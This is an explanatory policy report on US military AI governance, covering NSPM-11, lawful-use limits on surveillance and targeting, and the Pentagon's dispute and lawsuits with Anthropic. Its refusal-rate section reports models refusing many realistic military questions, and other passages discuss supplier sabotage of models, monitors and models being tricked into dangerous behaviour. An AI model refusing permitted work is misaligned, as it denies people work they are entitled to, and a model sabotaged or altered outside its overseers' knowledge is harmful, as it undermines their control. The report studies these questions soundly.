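Former defense officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office could speed up fielding but weaken independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). The effect on oversight then became harder for outsiders to judge, because by the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the removal and said that two Democrats on the armed services committees, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative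 Donald Norcross, had demanded the reports' return.

The CDAO was also short of staff to oversee responsible AI, with only three of its ten authorized positions filled as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring" and remove policy barriers.

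### The testing methods ordered in NSPM-11

The standard testing methods that Trump ordered were due on 3 October 2026, but none appears to be public as of early December. They may exist anyway, because Trump asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit them for White House review at suitable levels of classification, and required publication only "where appropriate". Secret methods can still catch faults, but outside researchers cannot point out what they miss, and companies without access cannot prepare for them.

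In October, the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency through which the Pentagon was to submit the methods, joined other agencies in publishing advice on managing AI incidents. That advice helps an organization after something has gone wrong, whereas the missing methods are for finding faults beforehand. The NSA also has a key role in a new government program for testing models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the program as voluntary. The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

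Trump also asked for a plan to build an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. A range could help with the realistic trials that do not fit into 30 days.

### Protection from the supplier

NSPM-11 adds a newer meaning of security, which is protection against the company that made the model. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on for their missions, or to prevent its use. They must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had a similar concern when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

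The fear is reasonable, because a unit that has planned an operation around a model is in trouble if the model stops working halfway through, whether because the supplier objects to the mission, goes bankrupt or makes a mistake. A remote off switch is also a target, because an enemy who broke into the supplier's network could use it.

Trump allowed agencies to meet the rule through "contractual clauses or other means", which leaves a large gap. A clause can make it a breach of contract to switch off a model, but a company that runs the servers keeps the capability. Removing it depends on where the model runs:

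| Arrangement | What the supplier could do during a mission |
|---|---|
| Requests travel to the supplier's ordinary servers | Refuse service, slow it down or swap the model |
| The supplier runs the model in a separate government cloud | Much the same, unless the government controls access to the servers |
| A copy runs on government hardware cut off from outside networks | Nothing remotely, though an expired license or a withheld encryption key could still stop it |
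| The government holds the model's files and everything needed to run them | Nothing, but it may also have no duty to repair faults |

Google Cloud already offers the third arrangement, with Gemini running on disconnected hardware authorized at Impact Level 6. Running every model this way would be expensive, and it is unclear whether the rule requires it for tools that few missions depend on, such as a chatbot for travel forms.

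To detect secret changes, the Pentagon can compute a fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in them. It would also need fingerprints of the filters and standing instructions around the model. A fingerprint of the model alone could have missed the change to Grok's instructions that led to its antisemitic posts.

The rule complicates safety updates. Developers regularly find that users can trick a model into dangerous behavior, and they normally fix the fault for all customers at once. Under NSPM-11, the government must first approve any material correction to a military system, and Trump did not define "material". If approval takes three weeks, the military runs a model with a known flaw for three weeks after civilian users have the fix. Officials could avoid the delay by approving every correction on arrival, but they would give up the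 protection the rule was meant to provide. The 30-day rule adds to officials' work because each new model is a material change.

A developer that can see how customers use its model may notice an agent deleting files or a stolen account asking for help with malware. NSPM-11 prohibits suppliers from being able to interfere, but it does not prohibit them from monitoring use. On a disconnected classified network, however, suppliers can do neither, so the Pentagon has to find such problems itself. To meet NSPM-11's controllability requirement there, the government needs enough trained people on duty to monitor its systems and correct them.

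Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, expected agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. A good contract could let the supplier send a correction and explain the flaw, give officials a few days to test the correction, and let operators return to the previous version if the new one caused problems. It could also require the military to report failures to the developer, with secret details removed, to help prevent the same failures in the next model.

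## Lawful use as the limit on military AI

Hegseth's definition of responsible AI ends with a promise to use AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department", but he did not list those laws. Five sets of rules matter most for AI, and two of them are policies that the executive branch wrote for itself.

| Rules | What an AI-enabled operation may not do | Who decides whether it obeyed |
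|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Attack civilians on purpose, attack without telling them from fighters, or harm them out of proportion to the military gain | The commander beforehand, with a military lawyer's advice; military investigators and courts afterward |
| Legal review of new weapons (policy) | Field a weapon whose nature makes it illegal | A Pentagon lawyer |
| The Constitution | Search Americans unreasonably or punish them for lawful speech | Judges, if someone can bring a case |
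| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Wiretap people in the United States for intelligence without the approval the act requires | A special court that works mostly in secret |
| Executive Order 12333 (policy) | Collect or keep information on Americans outside approved procedures | The agencies' own lawyers and inspectors, and the attorney general |

### How the rules work

The law of armed conflict covers every strike, whatever technology helped to plan it. Commanders must take feasible precautions to verify their targets. According to the Pentagon's announcement of the 2023 update to its Law of War Manual, attackers have a legal duty to presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates a military objective. If the Army's launcher detector flags a truck and the analyst knows nothing else about it, the legality of a strike depends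 on whether the software's flag is good enough information, and no rule settles that question for all cases.

Legal review comes earlier, before the Pentagon buys a weapon. In answers to a Swedish research institute, the Department of Defense said its policy requires an authorized attorney to check each weapon against US law and the country's international obligations, but sets no single formal procedure. This policy suits AI poorly, partly because a language model that ranks targets may not count as a weapon and so could escape review. Also, if the model inside a weapon changes every month, as Hegseth's 30-day target for new models would encourage, the system in use may soon differ from the one the attorney approved.

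FISA governs much of the spying inside the United States. Officials normally have to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that their target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. Instead, the court approved general procedures once a year.

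This surveillance also collects Americans' messages. If the National Security Agency (NSA) targets an arms dealer in Istanbul who emails a cousin in Ohio, it collects the cousin's half of the conversation, and analysts may later search for the cousin by name. Judges disagree about whether analysts need a warrant for that search. A federal appeals court in 2019 and a district judge in December 2024 lent support to the view that they do, while the surveillance court has rejected it, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*.

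Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027 under existing court orders (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

The lapse does not affect Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The Cato Institute (2026) noted that this order governs most of the NSA's overseas collection. Under it, agencies may collect and keep information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. No court has to approve those procedures, and a president can rewrite the order. Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, a contract that allows "any lawful use" of a model could cover this work as well as combat.

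### NSPM-11 on surveillance

In NSPM-11, Trump barred national security agencies from developing or using AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Banning unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law, but "unauthorized" may add a little, because an operation can be lawful in principle and still lack the right official's approval.

Trump defined neither word, and he did not define "surveillance". The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* made the same complaint. Definitions matter because officials have given ordinary words unusual meanings before. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous non-lawyers who consulted a national security lawyer, describes how the government has reserved the word "collecting" for searching a database and called filling it "gathering". Under that usage, a director of national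 intelligence could deny under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. An agency that stored everything and had a model read it could similarly argue that it was not conducting "surveillance".

It is also unclear whom these limits protect. Trump's memorandum required AI use to respect laws on the privacy of "American citizens", and EPIC objected that these protections belong to all "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. The memorandum's loose wording cannot cancel statutory rights, but it could lead an official to misapply them. The ban on unlawful surveillance is not restricted to citizens. The White House narrowed that promise to surveillance "against the American people" only in its fact sheet, which MeriTalk quoted.

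Trump rescinded President Biden's framework, which had prohibited some uses of AI and required extra checks for others. He ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex, which may contain some of the missing detail. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum had left the main problem unsolved. "The line exists; who holds the authority to set it does not," he wrote in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, which he wrote with Horowitz.

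### Bought data on Americans

Phone apps and websites record where people go, what they read and what they buy, and brokers sell the records to customers that include the government. According to Capital News Service's *Critics warn of loopholes as Congress debates extending spy powers* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden released documents in 2024 confirming that the NSA buys such data on Americans, and FBI director Kash Patel said in March 2026 that the FBI does too. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), a senator listed the Pentagon among the agencies that can buy location data without a warrant.

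Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys a year of location records and social media posts covering five million people in the United States. It uses a language model to find people among them who may be working for a foreign government.

The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, probably does not stop the office. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company, and Astral Codex Ten treats such data as the main exception to the government's freedom to analyze what it buys. But in that case police had forced the company to hand over the records. Patel confirmed that the FBI buys location data, so officials evidently don't think the ruling forbids purchases. FISA barely applies to the project because nobody is intercepting anything. The attorney general's procedures require a proper intelligence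 purpose, and catching foreign agents is one.

If someone instead asked the model for the people most hostile to a war, the data, the model and the purchase order would be the same as before. Only the purpose would change, and the office records that itself. Monitoring Americans solely for lawful speech would break the procedures and probably violate the First Amendment, but the people on the list would probably never hear about it. A request for Americans who "repeat foreign propaganda" would fall between these two requests, and the agency's own lawyers would decide whether it was acceptable.

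Before AI, the cost of labor prevented much of the surveillance that the law allows. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each of ten million posts would need about 42 working years to read them all. A model could do it in days or less. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical in which the government uses AI this way to give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

Defenders of such purchases can argue that it would be odd to forbid only the American government from buying records that advertisers and foreign spies can also buy. This is a decent argument for buying the data but a weaker one for using them, because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people and revoke security clearances.

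### A weapon that selects its own targets

Next, suppose the Army puts its detector on an armed drone that searches 100 square kilometers for up to two hours and attacks any vehicle it recognizes as a missile launcher. No American statute or treaty in force for the United States bans autonomous weapons as a class. Navies have long used automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would also include anti-radiation missiles and many loitering munitions. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls the lack of agreement on a definition a "critical gap".

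A lawyer reviewing the drone would ask whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. Suppose that in tests, 19 of every 20 vehicles it attacked were launchers. The law sets no minimum accuracy, so the lawyer could approve it for some settings and leave the rest to commanders. Using the drone would probably be lawful in an empty desert, where the twentieth vehicle is likely to be an abandoned truck, but probably not in a town full of fuel trucks.

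The commander also has to weigh the likely civilian harm before launch. The latest image may show an empty road, but refugees could be on it 90 minutes later. The law requires the commander to consider what is foreseeable and, where feasible, to call off an attack that has become unlawful. It does not specify how long a weapon may search based on one judgment. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quoted Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said commanders need "a confidence level" that such a system will stay within the law. The Pentagon decides how high that level has to be, through its policy on autonomy and its commanders.

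If the drone hits the refugees because of a software fault, it is harder to say who is responsible. The commander remains answerable, but a war crimes conviction generally requires intent or recklessness. If the commander had good reason to trust the tests, perhaps nobody committed a crime. The same can be true when a conventional missile malfunctions, but this gap in responsibility grows as commanders leave more of the target selection to software.

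Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on protesters or join a coup, and knowing this restrains rulers. As Astral Codex Ten pointed out, an autonomous force that obeyed every order would remove that restraint even if it made no mistakes. An order to massacre civilians is illegal, but the law does not require that weapons be able to refuse it.

### A target list approved in seconds

The third case can arise without autonomous weapons. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI tools sifted intelligence and flagged possible targets, and commanders made the final decisions. Retired general Michael Kurilla said that his former command had built a system to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours and that his successor was using it against Iran, Lyngaas reported.

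A rate of 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not prove that anyone was careless. Checking each target for 15 minutes would take 250 hours of work a day, which about 21 officers could do in 12-hour shifts. The quality of the checks depends on how many people do them and what they look at, and the Pentagon does not publish that information.

Suppose one officer has 20 minutes to approve 60 targets, and 95 percent of the software's choices are right. Three of the targets are wrong, and the officer has 20 seconds to check each of the 60. That is enough time to read a label and glance at a picture, but not to find out that the picture is three years old and the barracks it shows is now a clinic.

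Whether the approval is lawful depends on which precautions were feasible. If the targets are launchers about to fire, there may be only 20 seconds to review them. The officer could have taken longer if they are warehouses that will still be there tomorrow, and a lawyer would struggle to defend the haste. No rule sets a minimum review time, however. A decision-support system also produced the list, so the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy does not apply as long as a person approves each target.

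A strike in February 2026 hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 100 children. In May, it was still unclear whether AI had contributed. Corn told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. That test is sensible, but the military applies it to its own conduct, after the strike. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI can produce targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

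### The Pentagon's argument

In the January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth required models free of company rules that might limit lawful military uses. The reasoning behind this, which he and his officials later gave in pieces, goes roughly like this:

1. Elected officials and the commanders who answer to them, not companies, should decide how the country uses force.
2. The law already sets the right limits.
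3. So a developer should not add further limits, either in the model or in its contract.

The case for public control is strong. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, said the Pentagon would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", Lawfare reported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, compared such limits to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then choosing which missions it could fly. Rozenshtein distrusts the Trump administration, so he tested the principle on a later one. If a president elected in 2028 wanted to process asylum claims with a model and its maker refused to help, he thinks the president should be free to drop the supplier. A related objection to Anthropic, in Small Wars Journal, is that a founder's conscience can end up setting the rules for a war.

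There is also a reasonable case that the law is enough. Cherry (2021) concluded that the existing law of armed conflict, together with responsible state policy, can ensure the legal use of lethal autonomous weapons. That law mostly regulates whom an attack harms, so it can apply to weapons its drafters never imagined. Limits beyond the law can also lead to deaths. If a drone were better than a frightened young soldier at telling a rifle from a shovel, a company that refused to supply it would be putting civilians in danger. On surveillance, Congress has debated Section 702 several times since 2008, and members have introduced bills to stop agencies from buying data without a warrant. A defender can reasonably argue that if Congress leaves a practice legal after all that debate, it has chosen to allow it, and a company should not overrule that choice.

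Defense officials' practical argument against further limits is that operations unfold in gray zones where a supplier cannot judge what is necessary, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). Neither the supplier nor a model trained to refuse whole categories of request has the classified facts that determine whether a strike is lawful or a crime. If five suppliers each banned different uses, a staff officer would have to remember which model could help with which part of a plan.

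Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the first two steps. Officials with the right to decide can also choose to accept a limit, as buyers do whenever they agree to a license. The F-35 comparison is also weaker than it seems, because aircraft makers tell the military how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can safely fly. A developer that warns its model isn't reliable enough to select targets gives the same kind of advice. The Pentagon has a much stronger case against a developer that thinks its model would work but disapproves of the mission.

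### Four objections

Critics' first objection is that the law lags behind the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that mass surveillance with AI is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up", in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). Rozenshtein similarly wrote that "lawful" covers much more than it used to. The example of bought data supports them. Congress never had to decide whether an agency may read everyone's posts, because no agency had the staff to do it. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* adds that the United States has no federal privacy law to fall back on. The objection is weaker for the law of armed conflict, whose main rules apply to AI without amendment. The problem there is that words like "feasible" leave so much to the judgment of the people applying them.

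The people who decide what is lawful often work in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers concluded that he had inherent power to collect Americans' phone and internet records in bulk without warrants. Senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the program, but the public knew nothing about it at the time. Court rulings can be secret too. On 17 March 2026, the surveillance court found major compliance problems with Section 702, according to the Senate speech. In a letter that Senator Wyden read into the record on 30 April, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate intelligence committee asked for the ruling to be released within 15 days. As of 22 June, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that it had been.

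Secrecy makes trust in the people in charge more important. Michael Horowitz, who handled autonomous weapons policy in Biden's Pentagon, praised NSPM-11's emphasis on accountability but wondered whether anyone would trust this White House to act on it.

The limits can also change quickly. The Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists the Pentagon's rules on legal review, the law of war program and autonomous weapons as directives. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update of the autonomous weapons directive. If a contract permits any lawful use, the Pentagon can expand the permitted uses by relaxing its own policy, without asking the supplier. Surveillance rules can change quickly too. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorizing surveillance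 to fill the gap.

Finally, few people can sue. A court will hear a case only from someone who can show a concrete injury, and targets of secret surveillance rarely know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government was intercepting their messages. Criminal defendants sometimes get further, because prosecutors must tell them about evidence that came from such surveillance. An Iranian family whose house was wrongly included on a target list has almost no way to sue in an American court. NSPM-11 doesn't help surveillance targets or the family, since Trump included the usual clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

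### Replies

The Pentagon's supporters can answer that several of these complaints apply to companies too. A developer also interprets its usage policy in private and can rewrite it quickly, and a citizen can't sue a company for lifting a ban on surveillance. These flaws are a good reason not to treat company policy as a substitute for law, but they don't show that the law is adequate by itself. Even an imperfect second check can prevent misuse that the law doesn't.

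The most important reply is that Congress can legislate. Rozenshtein and Nguyen both want it to, because only a statute survives a change of supplier or president. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) goes further by proposing that the executive branch get congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. The Washington Times (2026) reported that members of Congress have introduced bills to require warrants and restrict data purchases. Members have also introduced bills on AI in targeting.

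History only partly supports this reply. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, more than 13 years after the program began and two years after a leak exposed it. The lapse of Section 702 shows that an expiry date gives Congress leverage, since members only had to withhold their votes. Even then, the agencies kept the power for another nine months. In November, Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform, while senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress arrived in January. A gap in the law can therefore stay open for years after AI has made it important, and "any lawful use" lets the Pentagon use that gap in the meantime.

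The other reply is that companies can decline the work. Rozenshtein thinks this largely settles the question of principle, since a developer can keep its limits, the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, and neither can compel the other. In practice, declining has become risky. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it insisted on limits, and NSPM-11 generally requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In a Lawfare article on military AI, Jessica Tillipman (2026) describes the result as "regulation by contract", in which procurement deals take the place of public rules. She considers this system flexible but "profoundly inadequate".

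A refusal also keeps the company out of a use it objects to more reliably than it protects the public. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a competitor, the refusal delays the use only until the Pentagon switches. A refusal would have more effect if every leading developer held to the same limit, but the Pentagon needs only one of them to agree.

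## Developers' limits and the contracts that replaced them

In the summer of 2025, four leading American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each had an agreement with the Pentagon's CDAO worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms are the best documented because the company later sued, and Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was to run for two years and cover AI work across the department.

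The Pentagon already knew about Anthropic's restrictions. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for national security work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With these terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

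Other developers had also relaxed their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policy, and in February 2025 Google withdrew a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

One reason is that AI companies want the Pentagon as a customer. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of many sizes and then interviewed some of them. They generally found the Pentagon attractive despite its contracting rules, which Bowne considered among the biggest obstacles. They preferred contracts that the two sides negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the work goes on. Bowne, a military lawyer, also recommended that the department develop an ethical framework with industry. Bowne finished the study in February 2023, though it is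 often dated to October 2025, when it appeared on a research archive. It therefore predates all of these agreements and doesn't cover how firms reacted to Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use".

### Three kinds of limit

A developer can restrict military use through its usage policy, the contract terms it negotiates, and the refusals it trains into the model.

| Limit | What it can stop | Main weakness | Who can remove it |
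|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Whole categories of use, if the customer keeps its promise | The developer may never learn of a violation | The developer, by rewriting the policy or granting an exception |
| Negotiated contract term | The same, with wording that fits one customer | The same | Both parties together |
| Trained refusal | An individual request, when someone makes it | The model can't check who is asking or why | The developer, by training a new version, or a customer that has the model's files and can retrain it |

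The first two overlap, because a usage policy binds a customer only through an agreement. Lin described the policy on Claude Gov as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically, and could not read the Pentagon's prompts or otherwise directly see how the department used the model. If an intelligence office had used Claude to sift through the social media posts of five million Americans, Anthropic would have known only if someone else had told it.

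Some developers add filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's commercial service has such filters. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Whoever runs a filter can change it without retraining the model.

An "any lawful use" clause removes the first limit and most of the second, but a model may still refuse a request that the contract allows, such as an officer's question about how a terrorist group builds its bombs.

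### How often models refuse military requests

A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the questions it is asked. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions without help from AI. The main writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic and common in military work, but also likely to trigger a refusal. The researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones. They searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't", then used another AI model to sort the matches into refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance.

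| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
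| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered the most questions of any public model, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest. Grok refused twice as often when it reasoned before replying. Some replies were blank, and the researchers thought filters around the models probably caused them. The researchers' company had built one of the military models on an open model from OpenAI. It answered only 3 percent of the questions, the same share as the original, so training a model on military material evidently doesn't make it willing to discuss military subjects.

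With 221 questions, chance alone can move a result near 40 percent by six or seven points either way, so Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus are roughly tied. Both differ from GPT-5.2 by far more than chance could explain.

The veterans deliberately chose questions that models might refuse, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5.2 refuses 95 percent of military work. On a second set of 1,500 questions, which AI models wrote as variations on the first, GPT-5.2 answered 15.9 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 53.7 percent. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets, but their answer rates were much higher on the second. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. They tested public versions of the models, which may behave quite differently from those on Pentagon networks.

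The study also cannot show how many refusals were mistakes. A question about explosives may be routine from a bomb disposal officer but alarming from a stranger, and a public model cannot reliably tell the two apart. The sensible remedy is a separate version for users whose identity the government has verified. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly with the agency and its partners to fix it.

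Trained refusals therefore add to existing law, but haphazardly. They can block lawful questions about terrorism, yet when an analyst asks a model to sort a list of accounts by topic, the model usually has no way to determine whether the accounts belong to Americans or what the office will do with the result. The study also complicates the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. The Pentagon expelled the company and accepted OpenAI's terms, but Anthropic's public models were far more likely than OpenAI's to help with these questions.

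### The dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare.

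Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's limits in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough when a mistake could kill people. That is mostly technical advice about a product, which a supplier is well placed to give. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This argument is partly a judgment about what the law should be, where a supplier has no special authority. Anthropic also wrote that abandoning its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so reliability was not its only concern.

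Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department's principle of all lawful uses. He later testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. This is probably the most damaging fact for Anthropic, because a commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an operation, though the company may have meant the offer as flexibility. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

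Michael also worried that Anthropic might disable its software. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor, reportedly the software company Palantir, about the use of Claude in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised his doubts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the later appeal ruling. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

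Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers defense systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

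These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is indispensable. Hegseth's defenders could reply that the danger is depending on a supplier the government doesn't control, which it can solve by compelling or replacing the supplier. That explains why the Pentagon might drop Anthropic, but not why it would stop defense contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

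Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to force the military to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then posted that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to Claude for every lawful purpose, and that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. He ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any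 commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Could Anthropic have shut Claude down?

The Pentagon justified the designation mainly with a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Lin found that the evidence contradicted this. Anthropic delivers a finished model that doesn't change until someone replaces it, and the company can't access, alter or shut down a copy on the Pentagon's systems. By the summer, government lawyers had stopped relying on Michael's claim.

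They argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a later version before delivering it. This is possible in principle, and the Pentagon needs new versions. But cloud providers and the Pentagon test each one before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests. Testing can miss a well-hidden fault, but it can miss one in other suppliers' models too. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so it had to argue that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

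### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026 because the two laws have separate routes for appeals. Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the California case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation during its review. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

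The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law with origins in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes: the law is about sabotage, malicious functions and similar subversion | No: it is enough that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
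| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No: the reason was the refusal of a contract term |
| Was it wrong to give no advance notice? | Yes | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic had a chance to respond later |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The rulings differ on the meaning of "supply chain risk" but are compatible, because Congress wrote the 2018 law more broadly than the one Lin applied. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but found that its motives made no difference. The majority also answered the argument about shutting Claude down, noting that Anthropic shapes the model's behavior in every new version and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

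Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to require deception, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same threat if it refuses a demand. Under the majority's reading, almost any developer that keeps training its models could meet the definition, so the ruling's effect depends largely on how often the Pentagon uses the power.

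The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Lin's best evidence was Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view is that Hegseth tied his threat to a contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal, though the dispute had already been in the news for weeks. Anthropic's public statements and its refusal of the contract term probably both motivated the government, and it is hard to say whether Hegseth would have gone as far if Anthropic had refused quietly.

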